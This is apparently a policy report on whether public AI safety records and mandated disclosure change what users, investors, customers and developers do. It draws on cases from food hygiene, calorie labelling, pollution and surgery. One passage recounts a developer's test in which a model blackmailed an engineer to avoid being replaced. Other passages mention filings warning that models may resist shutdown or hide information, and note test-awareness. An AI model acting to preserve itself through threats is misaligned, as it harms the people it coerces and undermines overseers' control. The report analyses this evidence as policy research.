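A simpler summary can leave out information that professionals need. Some of the compliance experts who tried the one-page format in *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) found it not detailed enough for their task, and one wanted more guidance on the complex parts of the system. This supports publishing several levels of detail. It also means that a study of ordinary readers won't show whether a record works for professionals.

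### What they believe

Labels certifying an AI system as trustworthy raise people's trust in it, at least in experiments. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine applying for a job through a fictional AI system, and showed some of them such a label. The label raised their intention to use the system by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale in the first study, of 128 people, and by 2.2 points in the second, of 232. The effect was large both times, but its size seems uncertain. An earlier survey of 302 people, in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (2023), also found that labels increased trust and willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high.

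A more detailed label in the second experiment increased trust further. But the extra detail was a list of seven principles for trustworthy AI, with no test results, so a company with a weak product would benefit from the label as much as a company with a strong one. Because MyJob doesn't exist, participants couldn't be right or wrong to trust it. The experiments therefore show that people believe an official-looking label, but not that the label helps them tell a good system from a bad one.

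Labels can also change how people see things that lack them. In a third experiment with 846 people, mostly in the UK, de Almeida and colleagues found that seeing a certified system lowered trust in an uncertified one. That effect is useful if every uncertified system is worse, but a small developer's system might be uncertified only because the developer is waiting for a verifier. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found a related problem with labels on AI-generated images. People relied on whether a label was present, and images without one misled them more. Participants also lost trust in the labels once they encountered mistakes.

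Warren and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment in which 5,151 people saw a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some also saw a confidence rating or a list of sources. These indicators had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy the answer seemed, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. This is reassuring for everyday questions, where people often discover mistakes, but less so for severe failures, which are too rare to correct anyone's first impression.

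### What they do with it

People can believe a warning without acting on it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. Participants saw either no label, a banner saying that the chatbot was AI, a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

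The plain AI banner had no detectable effect. The stronger warnings slightly reduced several measures of trust, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They didn't reliably make people less sure they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship.

| Outcome, compared with no label | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morality | −0.18 | −0.16 |
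| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between what people think of an AI and how much it influences them. The evidence for this is good on willingness to repair the conflict, at least for the strongest warning. It is weaker on being in the right, because −0.09 is close to −0.11 and a small benefit is still possible. The participants also had no better chatbot to switch to, but someone reading a public record before choosing a product might.

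Another experiment, with more than 1,500 Americans, tested labels on messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the messages shifted people's views by almost 10 percentage points, and that it made no difference whether the label named AI or a human expert as the author. Most participants believed the labels. The labels didn't necessarily fail, since a good argument is just as good if a machine wrote it, but the result is a reason to ask what readers are supposed to do differently once a fact is disclosed to them.

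None of these experiments gave people real safety results for models they could choose between. A publisher would most need a study that did this and followed the same people from noticing the record to choosing a product.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Researchers have had time to study how older disclosure rules affect behaviour and health. The most famous case is Los Angeles County, which began giving restaurants letter grades for hygiene in January 1998. In 2003, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hygiene scores had risen by about 5%, that customers had responded to the grades, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by 20%.

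The last figure became a standard argument for simple disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions have adopted restaurant grades since then. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited the finding on illness in 61% of the debates the paper identified.

Ho and colleagues argue that the fall in illness had another cause. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California before and after 1998. This comparison is fair only if illness would have followed the same path in both places without the grades. But a huge salmonella outbreak, which seems to have come mainly from one egg ranch, had struck Southern California in the preceding years and largely spared the north. As it ended, cases fell throughout the south, including in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade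 its restaurants:

| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998, when Los Angeles introduced grades | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test. They applied the original method to the other Southern California counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, although none had changed its policy. They found a fall of about 24% there, compared with about 27% when they repeated the analysis for Los Angeles. Because the method produced a similar fall where policy had not changed, its result for Los Angeles is not reliable evidence that grades caused the fall there.

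The original analysis also wrongly assumed that, outside Los Angeles, food-borne illnesses followed the same trend as other digestive illnesses. When Ho and colleagues dropped this assumption and accounted for the outbreak, the estimated effect of the grades fell to roughly zero.

Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by their conclusion in a reply with the same title. They acknowledge that the fall in Los Angeles is pronounced only in comparison with central and northern California, and insignificant in comparison with the rest of the south. They suggest this is because the grades also improved hygiene in neighbouring counties, which would make those counties a poor comparison group.

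The outbreak seems the better explanation. A spillover from Los Angeles doesn't easily explain why salmonella fell twice as fast in Orange County as in Los Angeles in 1998, or why the decline began before any restaurant had a grade. Still, the reanalysis doesn't prove that grades are useless. Outbreaks make hospital admissions so erratic that, as Ho and colleagues concede, the better methods could miss even a substantial effect. They also didn't re-examine the findings on hygiene scores and customers. There is still some evidence that diners used the grades, but no good evidence that this kept people out of hospital.

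### Calories on menus

Calorie labels are a closer match for a public record in one respect, because they give a number instead of a verdict. New York City made chain restaurants put calories on their menus in 2008. *Calorie Posting in Chain Restaurants* (Bollinger, Leslie and Sorensen, 2011) used data on more than 100 million Starbucks transactions to measure how purchases changed, with Boston and Philadelphia, which had no such rule, for comparison. The average purchase in New York fell from 247 to 232 calories, or 6%. Nearly all of the change was in food, and most of that came from people buying fewer items.

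Starbucks had already offered the same calorie counts in brochures and online. Bollinger and colleagues cite observations in fast-food restaurants where only 0.1% of customers paid attention to calorie information in brochures or on posters. Moving the counts to the menu mattered because customers could no longer miss them. Regular customers who bought from Starbucks both inside and outside New York also changed their orders outside the city, where menus had no calorie counts, so they had apparently learned something and weren't only reacting to the number in front of them.

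The 6% effect at one chain is larger than usual. Cochrane's *Can calorie (energy) labelling change people's selection and consumption of food*, a 2025 review, combined 16 randomised studies of 9,850 people. Labels reduced the calories people selected by 1.8%, or 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal. The reviewers have high confidence in this small effect but much less in the evidence on what people then ate.

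England required large food businesses to post calories from April 2022, and several studies cover most of the steps between publishing that information and people acting on it. *Calorie labelling and other drivers of takeaway food choices* reports how much labelling increased. *Assessing the impact of a mandatory calorie labelling policy* tracks how many adults noticed and used nutrition information, based on yearly surveys. *Evaluating the association between the introduction of mandatory calorie labelling and energy* reports interviews with 6,578 customers leaving 330 outlets, some conducted before the rule took effect and some after.

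| Step | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Calories posted where people choose | 21% | 80% |
| Adults who noticed nutrition information | 16.0% (2020) | 25.8% (2022) |
| Customers' estimates of their meals | Too low | Still too low, but by 61 fewer calories |
| Adults who used the information | 8.0% (2020) | 13.5% (2022) |
| Calories bought | | No significant change |

Noticing rose only 4.8 percentage points more than it did in countries without such a rule, so some of the rise would have happened anyway. The customer interviews are consistent with anything from a fall of 27 calories to a rise of 50, so they can't rule out a small benefit such as Cochrane's 11-calorie reduction. The English figures do show that people can become better informed without changing their purchases very much. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the law was meant to inform people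 or to help them lose weight.

### When mandated disclosure works

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think mandated disclosure mostly fails, and Ho and colleagues quote them calling it a "spectacular failure". People face far more disclosures than they could read, many don't understand the ones they see, and most would rather not study every decision. Legislators keep adding more because disclosure costs the government little and offends few people.

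Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more optimistic. They argue that disclosure works when it fits into decisions people already make, and when companies can see and respond to the change in their customers' behaviour. Their leading example was restaurant grades, which diners see while deciding where to eat. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once cited the grades as a model of simplicity, though they later doubted the reported fall in illness. Both sides therefore relied to some extent on a figure for that fall that has proved unreliable.

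The calorie evidence partly supports both sides. The contrast between brochures and menus supports Fung, Graham and Weil's view that the moment of decision matters. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider can point to the size of the effect, which was only 1.8% even under about the most favourable conditions a disclosure could have: one familiar number, next to the price, for a choice people make every day.

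Osprey's record meets the conditions for some readers much better than for others:

| Condition | Restaurant grade | Osprey's record, for a chatbot user | Osprey's record, for a hospital buying access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts bear on the reader's own choice | Yes | Privacy and reliability do; weapons risks hardly do | Mostly |
| They arrive at the moment of choice | Yes, at the restaurant | Only if the app links to them | Yes, if the contract requires a review |
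| The reader can grasp them quickly | One letter | No, with fifteen entries | Staff can take days |
| The reader has alternatives | Another restaurant | A few, unless an employer has chosen | A few |
| The company can see why customers leave | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes, if the hospital explains |

An ordinary user may never choose a model, because the company upgrades the one in the app they already use. The regime could give users a chance to choose by requiring a link to the disclosure in the menu where people pick a model, and a notice when the model changes. But no link will make a weapons risk affect someone's choice of chatbot. For such risks, the case for a public record depends on officials, large buyers and citizens who can press for changes, and few of them will read it themselves.

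### Readers who read for others

The usual reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider is that most citizens don't need to read disclosures if journalists, researchers and consumer groups do. For example, the Midas Project noticed an apparent conflict between OpenAI's safety framework and its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, and the public heard about it through the press without having to read the framework.

Intermediaries can also put information where people make choices. In *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with San Francisco and Yelp, the restaurant review site, to show the city's existing hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages. Intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. An alert shown only for the restaurants with the worst conditions reduced intentions by a further 9%. The study measured intentions, not actual purchases, but it suggests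 that a model's record might have more effect on a comparison site or in an app store than on the publisher's own page.

To inform the public, intermediaries need data they can reuse. Ho argues in *Fudging the nudge* that detailed inspection data lets them examine how well a food safety programme works and explain it more persuasively to consumers. Letter grades alone would not be enough, because inspectors in New York scored restaurants so inconsistently that the grades were unreliable. AI developers make this work harder than necessary. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), most system cards are PDFs or web pages, and very few have a structure that software can read. Anyone comparing six models has to copy the numbers by hand.

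Some people want this kind of information. Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 people, of whom six had used articles or online forums to learn about security and privacy and four wanted independent evaluations. One interviewee imagined a website that would audit every company and put the answers in a chart. Another would trust a mixture of government and private certification more than either alone.

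But readers who rely on intermediaries still have to find and understand what the intermediary publishes, and decide whether to believe it. They have to choose between a careful consumer group and a website that earns commission from one developer. AI tools are becoming intermediaries too, and people who ask a chatbot to summarise its own maker's privacy policy or system card are relying on the product to describe itself. Newspapers have to attract readers, so they may choose the most startling result over the most important one.

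The coverage of Claude Opus 4 shows how this can happen. In the model's system card, published in May 2025, Anthropic described a test in which the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails revealed that an engineer was about to replace it with another AI and was having an affair. The instructions told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to expose the affair, making this threat in 84% of runs even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values.

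Anthropic also explained that it had designed the scenario to leave only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. TechCrunch's headline was that the model "turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". The article described the fictional company and said the test made blackmail a last resort, but someone who saw only the headline could easily believe the model had threatened a real engineer.

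The headline reported that the model could behave this way, which was new and worth knowing, but left out that the setting was invented, that the model's choices were restricted, and how often it behaved this way. The coverage did very well at getting people to find and read the result, but less well at helping them understand it. Readers could also do little with the result, because they couldn't tell from the headline whether other companies' models would behave the same way. A comparable test of every model, with the conditions in the same sentence as the result, would have given reporters a better story and readers a reason to prefer one product over another.

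## Do they change what investors, customers and developers do?

Pension funds, banks and rival laboratories can pay people to read disclosures that most chatbot users will never open, and their decisions involve far more money. Few researchers have studied how these organizations respond to safety information about AI, so the best evidence on several points comes from other industries.

### How an event study works

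Economists measure investors' reaction to news with an event study. It compares a share's return after the news with the return that its usual relation to the market predicts:

- abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is the amount the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%, and α is its usual return on a day when the market doesn't move. Researchers estimate both from earlier trading. *The Price of Permission* (2026), for example, uses the period from 250 to 30 trading days before the event, so the news can't distort the estimates. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

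Suppose a listed cloud company owns 21% of Calder Labs, the invented developer of Osprey 3. The cloud company's shares have a β of 1.3 and an α of zero. The publisher posts Osprey's record on 8 March 2027, and it includes a bad result:

| Day | Market return | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | −1.0% | −1.3% | −3.3% | −2.0% |
| 9 March | +1.0% | +1.3% | +0.8% | −0.5% |

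The cumulative abnormal return over the two days is −2.5%. This could be chance, because shares also move for reasons nobody can identify. If the abnormal return on ordinary days has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the standard deviation of a two-day total is 1.5 × √2 = 2.1 points, so a fall of 2.5% is unremarkable. Researchers therefore average many events. With 25 independent events, the standard error would shrink to about 0.4 points, and an average fall of 2.5% would be hard to attribute to chance.

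### Share prices and AI news

Investors react to new models, although most studies measure which businesses investors expect to gain or lose. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 AI models, to identify companies whose shares tend to rise when AI use grows. Over the five days around frontier developers' releases, shares in the most exposed companies outperformed those in the least exposed by 1.7%. Adjusting for other known patterns in share returns reduced the gap to 0.9%, with weaker statistical support. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), an exploratory study, found that around one piece of AI news in February 2026, shares fell most in companies whose revenue the technology most directly threatened.

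The evidence on risks is weaker. If investors worry about a risk, they should demand higher returns from shares that are sensitive to it. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) tests this for several kinds of AI risk covered in the financial news, using 75 versions of the calculation for each. The result was significant in 24 versions for one kind of risk, in five for another and in none for two more. Chance alone might produce seven or eight significant results out of 75 at the 10% level.

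Jiang and colleagues found that share prices react less to incidents when the company had already disclosed the AI risk involved (cited in Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, *Whose Risks Count?*, 2026). Disclosure may have let investors allow for the risk in advance, but companies that disclose more may also differ in other ways.

Nobody appears to have published an event study of safety test results. One reason is that the best-known frontier developers were private companies with no daily share price. Until Anthropic listed in November 2026, outsiders could follow its value only through funding rounds and its shareholders' accounts. Amazon, for example, reported a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its stake in one quarter of 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. An investor's share price is a poor substitute for the developer's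 own. If a bad record cut Calder's value from $200 billion to $180 billion, the cloud company's stake would lose $4.2 billion. That is 0.4% of the value of a $1 trillion company, too little to distinguish from an ordinary day's movement in its share price.

Simultaneous news also makes investors' reactions hard to measure. A developer usually publishes its system card on the day it releases the model, along with prices and flattering benchmark scores, so researchers can't tell from the share price which of these mattered to investors. Rival releases often fall close together too, and *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) had to use a regression to separate those whose event windows overlapped. It found that yields on 30-year inflation-protected US bonds fell by 0.07 to 0.10 percentage points after releases of closed models and rose by a similar amount after releases of open ones,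 but several of these estimates could easily be due to chance. Publishing the record a week before release would make such studies easier, because investors would see the safety results before the product.

Investors may also have anticipated the news and moved the price earlier. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz estimates from prediction markets that disappointing third-quarter revenue lowered Anthropic's expected value by only about 4%, because people already knew the company had been through a difficult few months.

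All of these problems except private ownership affected Anthropic's first major safety news as a listed company. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares closed up 15.9% that day. The rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy them. Anthropic had also already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing.

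The shares had traded on only six earlier days, too few for a useful estimate of β. They were also extremely volatile, and had fallen by 13% on 24 November for no clear reason, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). AI shares had also fallen sharply in September, when Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down (Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*). We can't infer from either fall what investors think of safety.

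### What Anthropic's filing revealed

Before listing, Anthropic had to tell investors far more about its business than it had told the public. It published its registration statement on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter figures on 2 November. SEC rules require an independent accountant to audit the annual accounts in such a filing, but not the quarterly ones. A company can be liable for material misstatements in any part of the filing.

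The detail helped readers interpret alarming numbers. Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that $94.3 billion of this was a non-cash charge, mostly because the company's rising valuation raised the value of notes that could convert into its shares. The operating loss was $1.3 billion. Investors also learned that Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing (Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026)), and that two customers had provided nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue (Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*).

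Financial disclosure seems to have changed what investors would pay. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October and at $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances later that month. AI shares were falling generally, so the briefing may not explain the whole cut. The higher estimate came shortly after the press reported a draft's warnings of catastrophic harm, which evidently had not deterred these buyers.

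Anthropic was unusually frank about risk in its draft IPO filing. Risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The company warned that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure (IBTimes Australia, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*). It called models' awareness of testing "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (Business Today, *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’*). About 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one July week went to safety work, but the company did not disclose how much money it spends on safety (Hindustan Times, *May resist shutdown, mimic blackmail, hide info*).

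None of this is a verified account of the models. An accountant can confirm revenue from contracts and bank records but has no comparable way to check how a model behaves. Most of the warnings are also impossible to disprove. The statement that safeguards may fail is true whether testers got past them in 0 of 300 attempts or in 290. The claim about the training delay is more specific, but as Tech Trenches notes, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can confirm the new one. A buyer comparing Anthropic's models with OpenAI's would learn much more from the models' system cards.

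Even an investor who found something worrying could do little except sell. A company owned by the founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so other shareholders can't outvote the founders.

A prospectus also describes harm from the shareholder's point of view. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing presents harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. It mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. Chakravorti proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" about harms to everyone else. He has an interest in the proposal because he runs a register of AI harms that would help to fill this gap, but larger studies support his complaint.

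Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to the SEC filings of the companies involved. They checked whether each company had named that type of risk before the incident, and whether it named it in its next filing. In half of the cases it did neither. The gaps depended heavily on who suffered:

| Incident | Share whose risk type appeared in filings |
|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security breaches | 67% |
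| Harms to society, such as damage to the information people rely on | 2% |

Alphabet's filings, for instance, covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the kind of harm Turkish news sites suffered when changes to Google's search cut their traffic by 60% to 80%. Claude models did most of the coding, although they agreed closely with a human coder on a sample. The result depends on how finely one divides the risks, but even when Allmendinger and colleagues counted any mention of AI harm as a match, companies had missed 26% of incidents.

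More disclosure may not make filings more informative. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Cybersecurity warnings also became more common after SEC guidance in 2011 prompted companies to issue them whatever their actual exposure. Companies that warned of cyber risks had been more likely to suffer breaches later, but that link weakened after the guidance.

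Specific figures in a filing can change conduct even when they are already public. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) studied a US law that made listed mine owners report their safety records to investors, although a government website already published the same records. Citations for violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to mines whose owners did not have to file. The records contained no new facts, so the improvement probably came from putting them in front of investors and the executives who signed the filings. Requiring listed developers to include their public record in annual filings might therefore have some effect.

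### What customers do

*Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of AI documentation. It found that developers on Hugging Face filled in the training section of their model cards most often. They were least likely to fill in the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation, which a cautious customer would need.

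Liang and colleagues tested whether documentation affects demand. They added detailed model cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and compared the change in those models' weekly downloads with the trend for other models. The new cards were associated with a moderate increase in downloads.

This is encouraging for developers who worry that openness will drive users away, but 42 models is a small sample, and people can download a model without deciding to rely on it. The cards also contained instructions and other practical details, so people may have downloaded a model because they could see how to run it. To isolate the effect of safety information, researchers would need to add good safety results to some cards and bad ones to others.

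Nobody seems to have compared what organisations bought before and after seeing safety results, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses were consistently more transparent than those selling to consumers. This could be because corporate buyers ask harder questions, or because these companies have less to hide or more staff who write documentation. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain documents such as model or system cards when they buy language models. It is unknown whether agencies will reject a product because of these documents.

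Large customers could put pressure on a developer. Anthropic told investors that many of its biggest clients had no long-term contracts and could leave quickly. But its September 2025 customers were spending about nine times as much a year later, even though Anthropic had disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Growth slowed sharply that quarter, from 144% to 47%, which Mowshowitz attributes to unpopular models, a strong rival and Fable's data retention terms. The data retention terms are the most interesting item for a public record because they are a condition of release that affects customers directly.

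### How companies responded to older disclosure rules

The US Toxics Release Inventory is probably the most cited example of disclosure that changed companies' behaviour. In 1986, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, Congress required factories to report how much of each listed chemical they released. In an event study, *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the government first published the figures, in June 1989. In *Information as Regulation*, Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the 40 companies whose shares fell the most later cut their emissions more than other companies in their industries.

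The two studies suggest that investors can punish companies for bad news and that managers respond. They are weaker evidence of how much disclosure reduced pollution. Reported releases fell by nearly half over the following decade, but there were no comparable figures from before the inventory, factories estimated their own releases, and Congress tightened air pollution law in 1990. Some of the reported fall may also not have been real, because a factory that uses slightly less of a chemical can drop below the reporting threshold.

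Investors also seem to value disclosure itself. The 1964 Securities Acts Amendments required large companies traded outside the main exchanges to meet the reporting duties that listed companies had faced since 1934. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006) compared the companies most affected with similar listed companies that the change did not affect. Between the bill's proposal and the law taking effect, the affected companies' shares returned 11.5% to 22.1% more. They also gained about 3.5% in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply.

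Greenstone and colleagues think mandatory disclosure made managers focus more on shareholders' interests, but they can't tell how much of the gain came at the expense of insiders who had been exploiting their position. The study suggests that an AI developer might raise money more cheaply once outsiders can check its claims. It gives no reason to expect fewer harms to third parties, and a manager who focuses on shareholders might even take more risks with other people's safety.

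Fear of publicity can change what companies do even without pressure from investors. In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, began issuing press releases about employers that received fines above a cutoff, typically $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compares what happened after fines just above and just below the cutoff, since the fined workplaces were probably similar apart from the press release. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres committed 73% fewer violations than they otherwise would have. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same reduction. Employers seem to have worried mainly about how their own workers would respond.

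Johnson's study has the best design of the three, and it found an effect on companies that had not yet been in the news. Something similar could happen among frontier developers, which compete for a small number of researchers who care how their employer behaves. But a manager who reads a press release about an unguarded saw at a nearby company knows exactly what to fix, while there may be no known way to fix a model that fails a test of honesty.

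Surgeons' report cards show how publication can make things worse. New York began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s, adjusted for how ill the patients were, and Pennsylvania followed. New York's adjusted death rate fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992, which at first looked like a success. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in the two states with those in states that had no report cards. It found that surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania began operating on patients whose illness before surgery was about 4% to 5% less severe. The adjustment could not capture everything surgeons knew about their patients, so they could improve their scores by turning away the riskiest ones. Patients became better matched to hospitals, but overall costs rose and outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest.

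An AI developer could game its record in much the same way. Calder could improve its biology safeguard result by having Osprey refuse every question that mentions a virus, including a nurse's question about vaccines. It could also avoid selling to hospitals, where a failure is more likely to become a reportable incident. To discourage this, the record should show both how often the model refuses harmless requests and how often attackers get past its safeguards.

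### Have published results moved AI developers?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index prompted companies to disclose more in 2024, on an average of about 17 indicators each. The first edition, in October 2023, scored what was already public. For the second, seven months later, the researchers discussed the companies' reports with company staff over several months. Every company that appeared in both editions published something new. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, the new information earned roughly half of their points. Several companies revealed the computing power behind their flagship models for the first time.

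The ranking may not explain all of the gains, since months of requests might have worked without a score. Some of the answers were also easy to give, such as several companies' statement that they used no human labour to create training data. The 2025 edition showed that the gains did not last. Wan and colleagues note that five of the leading developers, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, finished in the middle that year. They suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little benefit in a high one. If they are right, a ranking would push the lowest scorers to improve without starting the "race to the top" hoped for in the California Report.

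The index measures disclosure, so it can't show whether companies changed their products. An audit of face analysis software offers better evidence. In 2018, researchers reported that systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii often misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested the systems again after all three companies had released new versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. The comparison is imperfect because those two had not been tested earlier, but it suggests that naming a company and giving it a specific number to improve can lead it to fix its product quickly. The companies also had a fairly clear remedy, which was to train on more varied faces.

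### Is disclosure enough without the power to stop a release?

Sexton, writing for the think tank Third Way, argues that a model that fails a safety review should not reach the public. A disclosure regime can't ensure this, because Calder could publish a very bad result and release Osprey anyway. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that existing state laws don't guarantee that developers' safety frameworks are adequate. ARI wants a federal regulator to set minimum standards. In an emergency, named officials could halt a model's development or recall it, but their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

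The older studies give this side a good argument. Companies in the toxic-release inventory improved over years, after people had already breathed the fumes, but even one successful biological attack would be too many. Disclosure also depends on someone being able to punish the company. Investors, workers and customers can do so, but the future victims of an attack cannot influence a release.

The usual reply is that disclosure costs much less than requiring approval before release. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $184 million a day. If a new model would add 5% to that, a review that delayed it for 30 days would cost the company about $280 million, while a months-long audit might cost $1 million or a little more. Users would also wait longer for the model's benefits. Sexton concedes that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act, and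 that giving the executive branch authority over releases invites political interference. Mistakes also do less harm under disclosure, because a publisher can correct a wrong entry, while a regulator that wrongly approves a dangerous model has also given the public false assurance.

Disclosure also produces the evidence needed for stronger rules. A regulator can't sensibly forbid the release of a model that completes more than 15 of 40 cyber tasks until somebody knows what such a score means in practice. ARI's minimum standards would draw partly on the commitments that developers publish, so its plan depends on earlier disclosure. This argument is persuasive for risks that grow gradually and leave time to learn. It is much weaker if a disaster provides the first clear evidence. Evidence also accumulates slowly when every developer tests differently.

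Disclosure and direct regulation are less opposed than the debate suggests. OSHA could inspect and fine the same employers it named in press releases, and the factories in the Toxics Release Inventory were also subject to pollution law. None of these studies shows that disclosure alone controlled a severe risk. Anthropic has proposed both requiring developers to publish system cards and giving the government power to block releases.

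A power to stop releases would work better alongside a public record of test results. Sexton writes that the government's June order against Fable 5 followed another company's report of a jailbreak rather than a systematic evaluation. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. If comparable test results for Fable 5 and its rivals had already been public, anyone could have asked why the order applied to only one company's models.
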